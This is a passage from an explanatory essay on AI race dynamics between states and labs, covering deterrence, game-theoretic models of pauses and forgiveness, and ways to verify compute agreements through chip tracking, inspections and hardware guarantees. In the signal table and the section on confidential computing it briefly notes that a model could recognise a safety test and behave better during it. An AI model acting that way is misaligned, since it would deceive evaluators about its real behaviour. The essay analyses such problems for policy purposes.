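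Both claims could have been true, since a company with many chips can still do a cheap final run. People who compared the $5.6 million with an American lab's entire budget were comparing the cost of one run with the cost of a whole company's work, a mismatch like that between two labs that count different kinds of training. Kaplan's later account of Anthropic's models makes a cheap final run more plausible, but it does not show DeepSeek's total spending or which chips it owned.

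AI Frontiers quotes a report that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations also said they were surprised by DeepSeek's success. Anyone who judged DeepSeek mainly by its access to chips was likely to underestimate it, whereas analysts during the missile gap had overestimated the Soviet Union by looking at what its factories could build.

### Deterrence when nobody can see clearly

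Errors of this kind matter most if a government is prepared to attack based on what it sees. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under it, no state would make an aggressive bid for dominance through superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles.

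The AI Frontiers commentary argues that this scheme has an observability problem, for four reasons:

- Compute, chips and data centres are incomplete measures of progress, because new algorithms or better use of data can matter as much.
- A breakthrough may come too quickly for a rival to detect it and respond.
- Many labs and sites work on AI, so intelligence services have a great deal to watch.
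- Spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to steal from it, and may itself provoke a response.

Each state also has reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage, whereas Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force. If both sides know that the evidence is poor, each may decide to attack first for fear that the other will attack by mistake.

Applying O'Neill's rule for accusations to sabotage shows that a chip count might not change a government's decision to attack. If the government thinks missing a real project would be 19 times as bad as wrongly attacking an innocent rival, it should attack whenever the chance of a secret project exceeds 5 percent. In the earlier example where existing chips are often enough, that chance is 14 percent after a large chip order and 7 percent after none. The government would attack in both cases, so the rival gains nothing by not buying chips,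 and the threat of attack does not deter it from buying them.

But wrongly attacking a nuclear power could start a war. If a wrongful attack would be half as bad as missing a real project, the threshold rises to 33 percent and the government attacks in neither case. In this example, chip orders affect the decision only if missing a project is between about 6 and 13 times as bad as a wrongful attack.

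Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection. They wanted states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, which would spare data centres that only serve consumers. Their plan also included communication and verification. They expected AI-assisted verification to help in the far future, when AI development needs less compute or is less centralised. If Kaplan is right about recent models, states may need it sooner than that.

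The table sets out the two readings of each signal, with silence listed separately because it tends to mislead in the opposite direction.

| Signal | Innocent reading | Hostile reading | Likely error | Fact that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip purchase | More customers, or fear of losing supply | Secret training run | False alarm | Share of compute spent on improving capabilities |
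| No visible purchase | Restraint | Smuggled chips, or a run on existing ones | Missed violation | A full inventory of chips and their uses |
| Clean safety tests | The model is safe | The model recognised the tests, or the lab chose what to report | Missed violation | Behaviour in real use, and the full evidence |
| New model release | Earlier work, or progress at a slower pace | Racing despite a pledge | False alarm | Dates of training, and the exact promise |
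| No release | Restraint | Stronger models in internal use | Missed violation | Capabilities of unreleased models |

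## AI race models: when forgiveness and better information can backfire

Forgiving an ambiguous signal makes sense only if a player can survive being wrong. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player usually can, because overlooking a real breach loses it only a few points and it can punish the cheat in later rounds. A lab can't recover this way if its rival uses one secret training run to gain a permanent lead.

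### When one breach can decide the race

Suppose lab A receives an alarm about lab B and must either forgive or retaliate, with δ = 0.9. If B is honest, forgiving keeps both labs cooperating and earns A 30 points, while retaliating starts the alternating feud between two tit-for-tat players and earns A 26.3. If B is cheating and means to continue, retaliating at once earns A 1 point a round, or 10 in total, while forgiving earns it 0 in this round and 1 in every later one, or 9 in total. Forgiving therefore gains A 3.7 points if B is honest and loses it 1 if B is cheating, so A should forgive unless it is at least 79 percent sure that B is cheating.

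Now suppose an unanswered breach may give B a permanent lead. The table shows how sure A must be that B is cheating before A should retaliate, depending on how bad losing the race permanently would be for A.

| Chance that an unanswered breach is decisive | Losing is worth 0 | Losing is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 79% |
| 10% | 66% | 24% |
| 50% | 40% | 6% |
| 100% | 27% | 3% |

In the earlier example of lab B's monitoring, one alarm raised the suspicion of cheating from 10 to 47 percent. A lab with that much suspicion should forgive a breach it can reverse, but not one with an even chance of being decisive. If losing were worth −100, its 10 percent suspicion before any alarm would be enough to make it race.

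A permanent lead also makes cheating more tempting. At δ = 0.9, generous tit-for-tat can safely forgive up to about 26 percent of defections. If a forgiven defection earned the defector 5 points in every later round, that limit would fall to about 3 percent.

These figures assume that A can still stop B from gaining the lead. If A discovers B's defection too late, retaliation cannot help, so how much A can safely forgive depends on how much time it has to respond.

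### How a pause shortens the response window

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that time for two countries. A leader and a follower six months behind it agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The model then asks whether either would rather advance in secret:

1. The follower secretly resumes its research. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from learning what the leader already knows. That source dries up as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to erase a six-month lead.
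2. The leader must discover the advance and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time a restart takes, which is zero in the main example.
3. Monitoring produces an average of m findings a month, so it catches a secret advance within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). After a timely finding, the leader restarts and both countries race.
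4. The follower complies if the chance of being caught makes cheating worth no more than cooperation.
5. Both countries pay for the monitoring, and each refuses the agreement if its share costs more than it gains from cooperating.

In the example, T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. A country that cheats undetected scores 2.2 points more than it would in an open race, while one that complies scores 1.5 points more. Cheating therefore has no advantage over complying if it goes undetected at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent, of the time. Monitoring has to catch only 32 percent of secret advances, which requires m = 0.032 findings a month if the window is 12 months long. This lowers each country's score by 0.86 points, at 27 points per unit of m, well below the 1.5 points a country gains over an open race by complying.

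However, the countries keep adding chips during the pause. In the example, their compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability every year. A secret programme that starts later therefore closes the same gap faster. The leader has less time to respond, and both countries need more frequent findings to deter cheating.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost per country | Gain left after paying it | Findings a country could overlook |
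|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 43% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 | 33% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 20% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 | 3% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 | None |

Neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month, and that rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. At month 24, enough monitoring could still deter a secret advance, but it would cost each country more than the agreement is worth.

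The last column extends the model to forgiveness. If a country randomly overlooks a share g of findings, it needs 1/(1 − g) times as many to deter cheating equally well. This is possible only if g is at most 1 − 6.89/w. At the start of the pause the country could overlook two findings in five, but by month 18 it could overlook almost none, even though the visible gap between the countries had not changed.

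Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the first day. Cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends cooperation to month 25.5, because a safer agreement is worth more to both sides.

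In this model, deterring a rival from cheating takes much less monitoring than stopping one that cheats anyway. The lowest rate of monitoring that deters cheating would still let 68 percent of secret advances succeed. The most monitoring both countries would accept at the start catches 49 percent of secret advances. Catching 90 percent would take 5.2 points from each country, more than three times what each gains from the agreement.

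### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. Several inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring. The month at which cooperation fails is therefore not a forecast. The shrinking window is a more robust result because it follows from any growth in research capacity during a pause. Better algorithms that reached the follower would shorten the window just as more chips would.

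Closely matched rivals have less time to cooperate. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring. At half that cost, an agreement could at least begin. The main example also gives the follower a fixed window of 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. If that window shrinks too, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

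The example treats overtaking a paused leader as a decisive success, but it may not be. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and nobody responds for 36 months, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the last milestone first. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it before then, for instance to gain a military advantage.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. Gan's payoffs assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the underlying scenario implies 80 percent. At that level of danger, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a secret advance, so the threat doesn't deter the follower. A race becomes safe enough for the threat to work only after 6.1 months of safety research. With these risks, cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

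The model contains no false alarms, so overlooking a finding does harm and brings no benefit. Gan notes that false findings could make agreement harder. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose they give two honest countries a 10 percent chance of sliding back into a race, which lowers the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.35. In Gan's formulas, this raises the shortest workable window from 6.89 to 9.8 months, so cooperation ends at about month 8. Forgiving some findings would prevent some of these needless races but would require more monitoring.

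The model leaves out two other factors, one that could make cooperation easier and one that could make it harder. Countries decide only once, so they can't reward good behaviour later, and Gan expects repeated renewals to make cooperation easier. The cost of monitoring covers only resources, not the danger that inspections expose secrets an enemy could use, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare.

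### Why knowing a rival's capabilities can raise the risk

Gan's model suggests that more information is better as long as it is affordable. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster for everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e measures enmity.

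The table applies their formulas to two teams. A larger μ means that capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities, even their own | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

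A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak and is more careful when it is strong, because a strong team will probably win anyway. This limits the danger, since a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If both capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the weaker team takes no precautions, so its score equals its full capability. To win, the stronger team must keep its safety level no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster 80 percent of the time. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

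Public information can also reduce the chance of disaster, as in the last row, where the chance falls from 56 to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

In the earlier model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. A state whose score is higher by x wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−dx)), where e is here the mathematical constant and d measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if d is 1, 73 percent if d is 5 and 98 percent if d is 20.

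Learning each other's capabilities then has two effects. States that turn out to be far apart in capability compete less, because the one behind has little hope of winning. States that are close cut their precautions to get ahead. For one set of values, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, the first effect is stronger when d is below 6, and the second is stronger above that. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information only when enmity is high and small leads are likely to decide the race.

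Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive when a technology improves on an existing one. If they are right, publishing capabilities is riskier among labs scaling up familiar methods than it was when those methods were new. It also matters whether a small lead in AI would bring a lasting victory, an assumption of the model that several of its critics doubt.

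Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical cases. They argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the American build-up during the missile gap, when Soviet boasts did not show the United States what the Soviets really had. Sputnik, by contrast, spurred the Americans on by proving that the Soviets were slightly ahead in a close race. Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite programme, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. These cases fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because the theorists picked them to illustrate it.

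*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a dynamic model in which an uneven race can be more dangerous than a close one. States can wait until they understand a technology better, or use it early and risk a shared disaster. A fairly capable laggard that is strongly hostile to the leader gambles on early use, so the danger falls if it catches up. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits unless it catches up. Telling a state that it is behind could therefore make it more cautious or more reckless, depending on how far behind it is and how much it fears losing.

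### Information about capability and about conduct

None of these results implies that rivals should stop checking whether an agreement holds. The players in the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu make no agreement, so they have no limits to break. They learn how strong a rival is, whereas parties to an agreement need to know whether a rival has complied. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information plays a different role when states can agree on limits and make their own behaviour depend on each other's.

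The two kinds of information are easy to separate under some limits. For example, an inspector can confirm that a lab ran no training job above an agreed size without revealing how good its models are. They are harder to separate when labs promise to improve their capabilities more slowly, because checking that promise requires measuring the capabilities of unreleased models. An inspector could still report only the change. If two labs had agreed to improve by no more than 5 points a year on some test, each could learn that the other had stayed within the limit without learning its score.

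Rivals can still estimate how strong a lab's internal models have become by testing one model it has released and adding the reported changes. If the agreement then collapsed, both sides would enter the race knowing that they were close, which Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous when enmity is high.

Their figures in the first row of the table allow a rough comparison, assuming there is no danger while an agreement lasts. If the agreement collapses, the chance of disaster is 33 percent when capabilities are private and 42 percent when they are public. Revealing capabilities therefore reduces the overall danger if it makes a collapse less likely by more than about a fifth, for example by lowering its probability from 40 to 30 percent. Reports on conduct alone avoid this trade-off if they reassure rivals equally well.

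Rivals can also trade capability. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact is self-enforcing if both sides lose by ending it. Both sides have to know who is behind, so here information about capability helps make the agreement possible.

### How people respond to falling behind

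The theories disagree about laggards, and experiments with people offer some evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, analysed 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, players chose to develop a technology safely and move forward one step, or unsafely and move forward 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or shared them if the players tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had developed unsafely.

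The researchers varied the highest possible risk of a setback, for a player who was unsafe in every round.

| Highest possible risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

In the 90 percent treatment, people chose the unsafe option more than half the time, even though two players who were always unsafe could expect only about 7 points each, compared with 59 for two who were always safe. The scoring helps explain why. A player who makes a single unsafe move in a nine-round race against a rival who makes none wins by half a step and takes the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. That move raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99 and lowers the rival's to about 9. If the unsafe move comes in the last round, the rival has no chance to respond.

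The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of what a player did next. If the player had just been safe, seeing the rival act unsafely multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, each step behind multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This effect barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and did not reach it in another. After rounds in which only the player had been unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

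Both findings also came from exploratory analysis. The researchers had preregistered two predictions, that a higher maximum risk would make people act more safely and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but neither held up. In the preregistered statistical model, even the effect of the rival's last move narrowly missed significance. The researchers caution that the associations do not establish what caused the choices.

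Participants saw their rivals' moves without error, so the experiment did not test misreadings. But if people copy unsafe moves, they would probably react the same way to a safe move they misread as unsafe. If falling behind also pushes players to take risks, forgiveness would be even harder, because overlooking an unsafe move lets the rival pull ahead.

### When self-interest favours a pause

These incentives change when a race is dangerous enough. Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a state that cares only about itself prefers a moratorium on superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1 to a state, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, so W measures how much winning matters. Racing improves a state's chances against a rival that pauses, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. The parameter σ measures uncertainty about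 the technology. When σ is low, a small advantage is likely to decide the race.

The table shows how large C must be for pausing to be a state's best choice. "Behind" and "ahead" refer to a capability gap of 0.2.

| State's position | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
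| Ahead, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Any value | 1.4 |
| Behind, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

For the level rivals in the first row, the effect of a misreading depends on C. Below 1.6, both race whatever they see. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, so one alarming signal can start a race that neither wants. Above 8.9, a state would pause even with proof that its rival was racing, because racing in response would only worsen its own position. It can therefore forgive any signal.

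Roussel and colleagues point to polls, expert warnings and new government safety institutes as signs that people see losing control of AI as increasingly harmful. These are indirect evidence of how leaders would weigh catastrophe against defeat. A state that considers defeat nearly as bad as extinction has a C close to zero. The 15 percent risk is also an assumption, based on surveys of AI researchers. If it were 5 percent, level rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 would match a pause only if C were above 2.9. The model allows only one choice, so it leaves out retaliation and learning. Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about who is ahead to make a moratorium easier, in line with Armstrong and colleagues, but they have not yet modelled it.

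Self-interest is a limited basis for restraint when the race is unequal. Suppose both states put C at 2 and one has a lead of 0.2. The leader would pause even if the laggard raced, because its lead gives it a good chance of winning safely. The laggard sees little hope of winning without racing, so it would race even if the leader paused. The leader gains nothing by retaliating, so the laggard can count on it to overlook the breach. To hold the laggard back, the leader would need a way to hurt it without resuming its own race, or terms that make pausing worth more to the laggard.

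## Verification between states

Two states that agree to limit AI need verification, meaning agreed procedures and technical means for checking that each keeps its commitments. Verification has to reduce false alarms as well as missed violations, because two states that retaliate can keep punishing each other for years over a breach that never happened. The findings have to arrive within the response window, which in Gan's model shrinks from 12 months to less than 6 within two years. Both states also need to see the same findings, or one may mistake the other's punishment for an unprovoked breach.

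### Following one chip order

Suppose countries A and B agree that for a year neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. B learns that a company in A has ordered a hundred thousand AI chips, and puts the chance of cheating at 20 percent. A could cheat by carrying out the forbidden run in the data centre where it says the chips are going, by diverting the chips to a secret site, or by splitting the run among small data centres that the agreement exempts. The new chips could also serve customers while A trains the model on older chips that it never declared.

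A first declares where the chips will go and what they will be used for. A would lie if it meant to cheat, so the declaration alone rules nothing out, but it gives inspectors a claim to test. It also spares them from having to judge A's intentions, which B cannot see. If A must declare all its AI chips, any chip found at an undeclared site is a breach, whatever A was using it for.

Inspectors then follow the chips from the factory to the data centre, which rules out diversion on the way. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend concentrating on chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, so inspectors have fewer places to watch. Tracking does not reveal chips that A acquired before tracking began.

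If A let them in, inspectors could already count the chips at the data centre and install cameras to show that none leave. A chip could also prove its rough location by answering signals from servers in known places. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within two milliseconds of the server's signal must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The method relies on a secret key inside each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

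The count can be slightly off. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 8,000 chips like those in the earlier calculation a whole year. If inspectors find 99,800 chips instead of 100,000, the missing 200 may have failed or never arrived, and they are too few to matter on their own. But if A has forty such data centres, 200 missing chips at each would together be enough for a forbidden run, so the agreement also needs a limit on how many can be missing nationwide.

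Inspectors now know where the chips are but not what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its jobs and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A hundred thousand chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year, and the forbidden run needs about 69 million. Inspectors can therefore rule it out only if they account for at least 92 percent of the hours. For a million chips, the figure rises to more than 99 percent. To check the register, inspectors can take a sample of the jobs and rerun them in a data centre that both countries trust.

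That leaves the places inspectors never visit. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying can reach these, though nobody can promise that they will.

The table covers 100 such orders, and each column counts the cases in which the checks so far have found nothing. The figures assume that tracking and counting expose 90 percent of diversions, that workload checks expose 90 percent of forbidden runs at declared sites, and that people and spies expose half of the remaining violations.

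| What A is doing | Before any check | After tracking and counting | After workload checks | After whistleblowers, interviews and spying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Forbidden run at the declared site | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chips diverted to a secret site | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Run split among small exempt sites | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Run on older, undeclared chips | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
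| **Chance of cheating** | **20%** | **16%** | **8%** | **4%** |

Suspicion of an honest buyer falls from 20 percent to 4 percent, which may be enough to stop B from retaliating. Small exempt sites and undeclared chips account for more than three quarters of the remaining violations, so further checks at the declared data centre would add little.

A hundred thousand chips could finish the run in 29 days, so an inspector who visits once a year, on a random day, has an 8 percent chance of arriving during it. Inspectors therefore need logs and camera footage that A cannot alter. With these records, quarterly visits would expose a run at a declared site within about three months of its start.

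### Six layers and how ready they are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification in a similar way. States have to check that declared uses of compute follow the rules and that no large undeclared uses exist. The paper covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and draws on 18 interviews with experts. It describes six layers of verification, any one of which could in principle be enough to verify compliance once fully built.

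| Layer | What it provides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A log of what each chip has run | Unsolved security problems; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use, to check that declared jobs add up to the total | Analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
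| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. A state determined to cheat could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Several layers together should detect more cheating than any one alone, as with the combined indicators discussed earlier, provided they do not share a weakness.

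The layers also differ in whether both sides can see the evidence. A network tap that both countries have approved can produce a report for both. An intelligence agency usually keeps its findings secret to protect its sources, so intelligence may reduce one government's uncertainty while leaving the other unable to understand why the first government reacted as it did.

Scher and Thiergart are also cautious about technology and judge that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research. Yet they think states could verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, a government that lets inspectors into its data centres doesn't have to wait for a tamper-proof chip. But granting such access is politically difficult, especially between the rivals who most need verification.

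Hardware-enabled guarantees aim to reduce that cost. In *Part III* of a series on the idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small "guarantee processor" that sits beside an AI chip and can prove what the chip has done or prevent it from breaking a rule. A sealed case would disable the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Aarne and Petrie expect that states could introduce a basic system fairly quickly, with much stronger assurance coming later.

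States would also have to trust the factory that makes the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests on a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. For 8,000 devices, roughly the number needed for the year-long run, the chance is above 99.9 percent. For a single device it is only 0.1 percent, yet one may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run than model theft.

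Such devices can also raise false alarms. If 100,000 seals each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, an honest operator would report about ten apparent cases of tampering that year. The agreement would need to treat a few scattered failures differently from hundreds in one building.

### Distributed training and undeclared chips

An agreement will probably exempt small data centres, since inspecting all of them would be expensive. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, which links chips at different sites to train one model, could make this exemption unsafe. A site with 5,000 of the chips in the example would complete only 63 percent of the forbidden run in a year. If the links between sites caused no delay, two such sites would finish it in about 290 days and twenty in about a month. Slow links cause delays, but better methods of distributed training would reduce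 them.

One response is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas a finished model mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones. It could run a finished model for customers but would be of little use in a large distributed training run. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. A lab could still use such groups to generate practice material for reinforcement learning elsewhere, so the agreement would have to say whether that counts as training.

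Undeclared chips are harder to deal with. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, including chips without a guarantee processor. A registry works well for future production, but for chips already in private hands it depends on honest declarations and old sales records, which miss smuggled chips. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make verification easier by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, though the controls also encourage smuggling.

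All these gaps become more serious as training requires less compute. If better algorithms let a lab reach the same capability with 10²⁵ operations, a year-long run would need about 800 chips instead of 8,000. Inspectors would then have to account for more than 99 percent of the chip-hours at the hundred-thousand-chip data centre. Kaplan's figures for recent Claude models suggest that governments should expect the threshold to fall during any long agreement. Baker and colleagues also distinguish verifying a technical rule from choosing one that works. A model proven to have been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may still be unsafe.

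### Inspections that reveal too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that the main obstacle to arms control is finding a level of inspection that can show a state is complying without revealing to its rival how to defeat it. In some rivalries no such level exists, so the states keep arming even though both would prefer a limit. Coe and Vaynman support this with evidence from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War.

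The two conditions can conflict under the standard payoffs. Suppose a state that cheats gets 5 points if nobody notices and 1 if inspectors catch it, while a state that complies gets 3. Inspectors then have to catch at least half of all violations to deter cheating. But each state would get 1 point without an agreement, so it will accept inspections only if it loses no more than 2 points from the secrets they expose. If inspections that catch half of all violations make each state lose 3 points, no agreement is possible. If a less intrusive method catches as many violations but reduces that loss to 1 point, both states gain.

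An AI data centre holds secrets that rivals want. A visitor might learn how a lab trains its models, and a thief could copy a finished model. Military users may also run their own systems on the same chips. A state that refuses inspectors may therefore be protecting secrets rather than hiding a violation.

Iraq shows how badly other states can misread a refusal to cooperate with inspectors. It had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons by the mid-1990s but continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. Its fears of espionage had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In 2003 the United States and Britain treated Iraq's obstruction and incomplete records as signs of hidden weapons, invaded, and found no stockpiles. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could presume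 a violation when a party refuses to cooperate with verification, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This presumption prevents a violator from escaping consequences by refusing inspection, but it is fair only if inspections protect legitimate secrets.

Technical proposals try to protect sensitive data by reporting only the result of a check. Location checks can show roughly where a chip is without revealing what it is computing. With confidential computing, a protected area of a chip runs only programs that both sides have approved. Inspectors could test a lab's model there without seeing the model, and the lab would not see the test. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The method also would not stop a model from recognising a test and behaving better during it.

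Even if a device is secure, both sides still have to trust it. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. A Chinese official might reasonably suspect the same of an American guarantee processor. One remedy is to put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs disagree. A hidden weakness in one processor would then not be enough to compromise the system. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, the duplication raises the added cost from 5 percent to 10 percent. Another remedy is for each bloc to build the sealed cases that protect the other's chips.

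### A violation that inspectors never looked for

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and production of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States voiced suspicions the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several American scientists found this plausible. The programme's scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

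Other governments had no agreed right to visit, so they could not settle which account of the outbreak was true. The lack of such a right also encouraged a false belief on the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans had secretly kept their own programme, though President Richard Nixon had ended it in 1969.

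The case is also a warning about relying on whistleblowers. If 30,000 people worked in the programme for 15 years before the first senior insider defected, the rate was one such defection per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would have about a 0.1 percent chance of exposure each year. The rate for an AI agreement could be far higher, because most Biopreparat workers knew only a small part of the programme, Soviet citizens could rarely travel, and nobody offered them protection or a reward. A whistleblower programme would have to change such conditions to reach the 50 percent assumed in the earlier table.

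### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

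The United States called the radar a violation but stayed in the treaty. It kept raising the issue, and later said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union corrected the breach. In 1987 Soviet officials let American congressmen visit the site, and construction stopped soon afterwards. Two years later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

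Argument succeeded here partly because the United States could safely wait. The radar was years from completion, satellites could track its construction, and one radar would not have given the Soviet Union an effective national defence. The United States could also penalise the Soviet Union by withholding the new treaty, without building a missile defence of its own. Critics could fairly reply that the Soviet Union went six years without a serious penalty, and that it gave way because Mikhail Gorbachev had changed its foreign policy. A state that discovers a month-long training run would not have that much time, unless the resulting model took much longer to become dangerous.

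### A place to ask questions

The Standing Consultative Commission let the United States and the Soviet Union discuss apparent breaches before reacting to them. They created it in 1972 to support the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the accompanying interim agreement on offensive missiles. Delegations met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. Either side could ask about an ambiguous act, offer information or propose a clearer rule.

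Its early cases covered several kinds of error:

- In 1973 the United States asked about new silos in Soviet missile fields, which looked like illegal missile launchers. The Soviet side said that they were command posts, and later American intelligence supported this.
- The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos hid the work inside from satellites. The United States said the shelters protected the work from bad weather, and eventually made them smaller.
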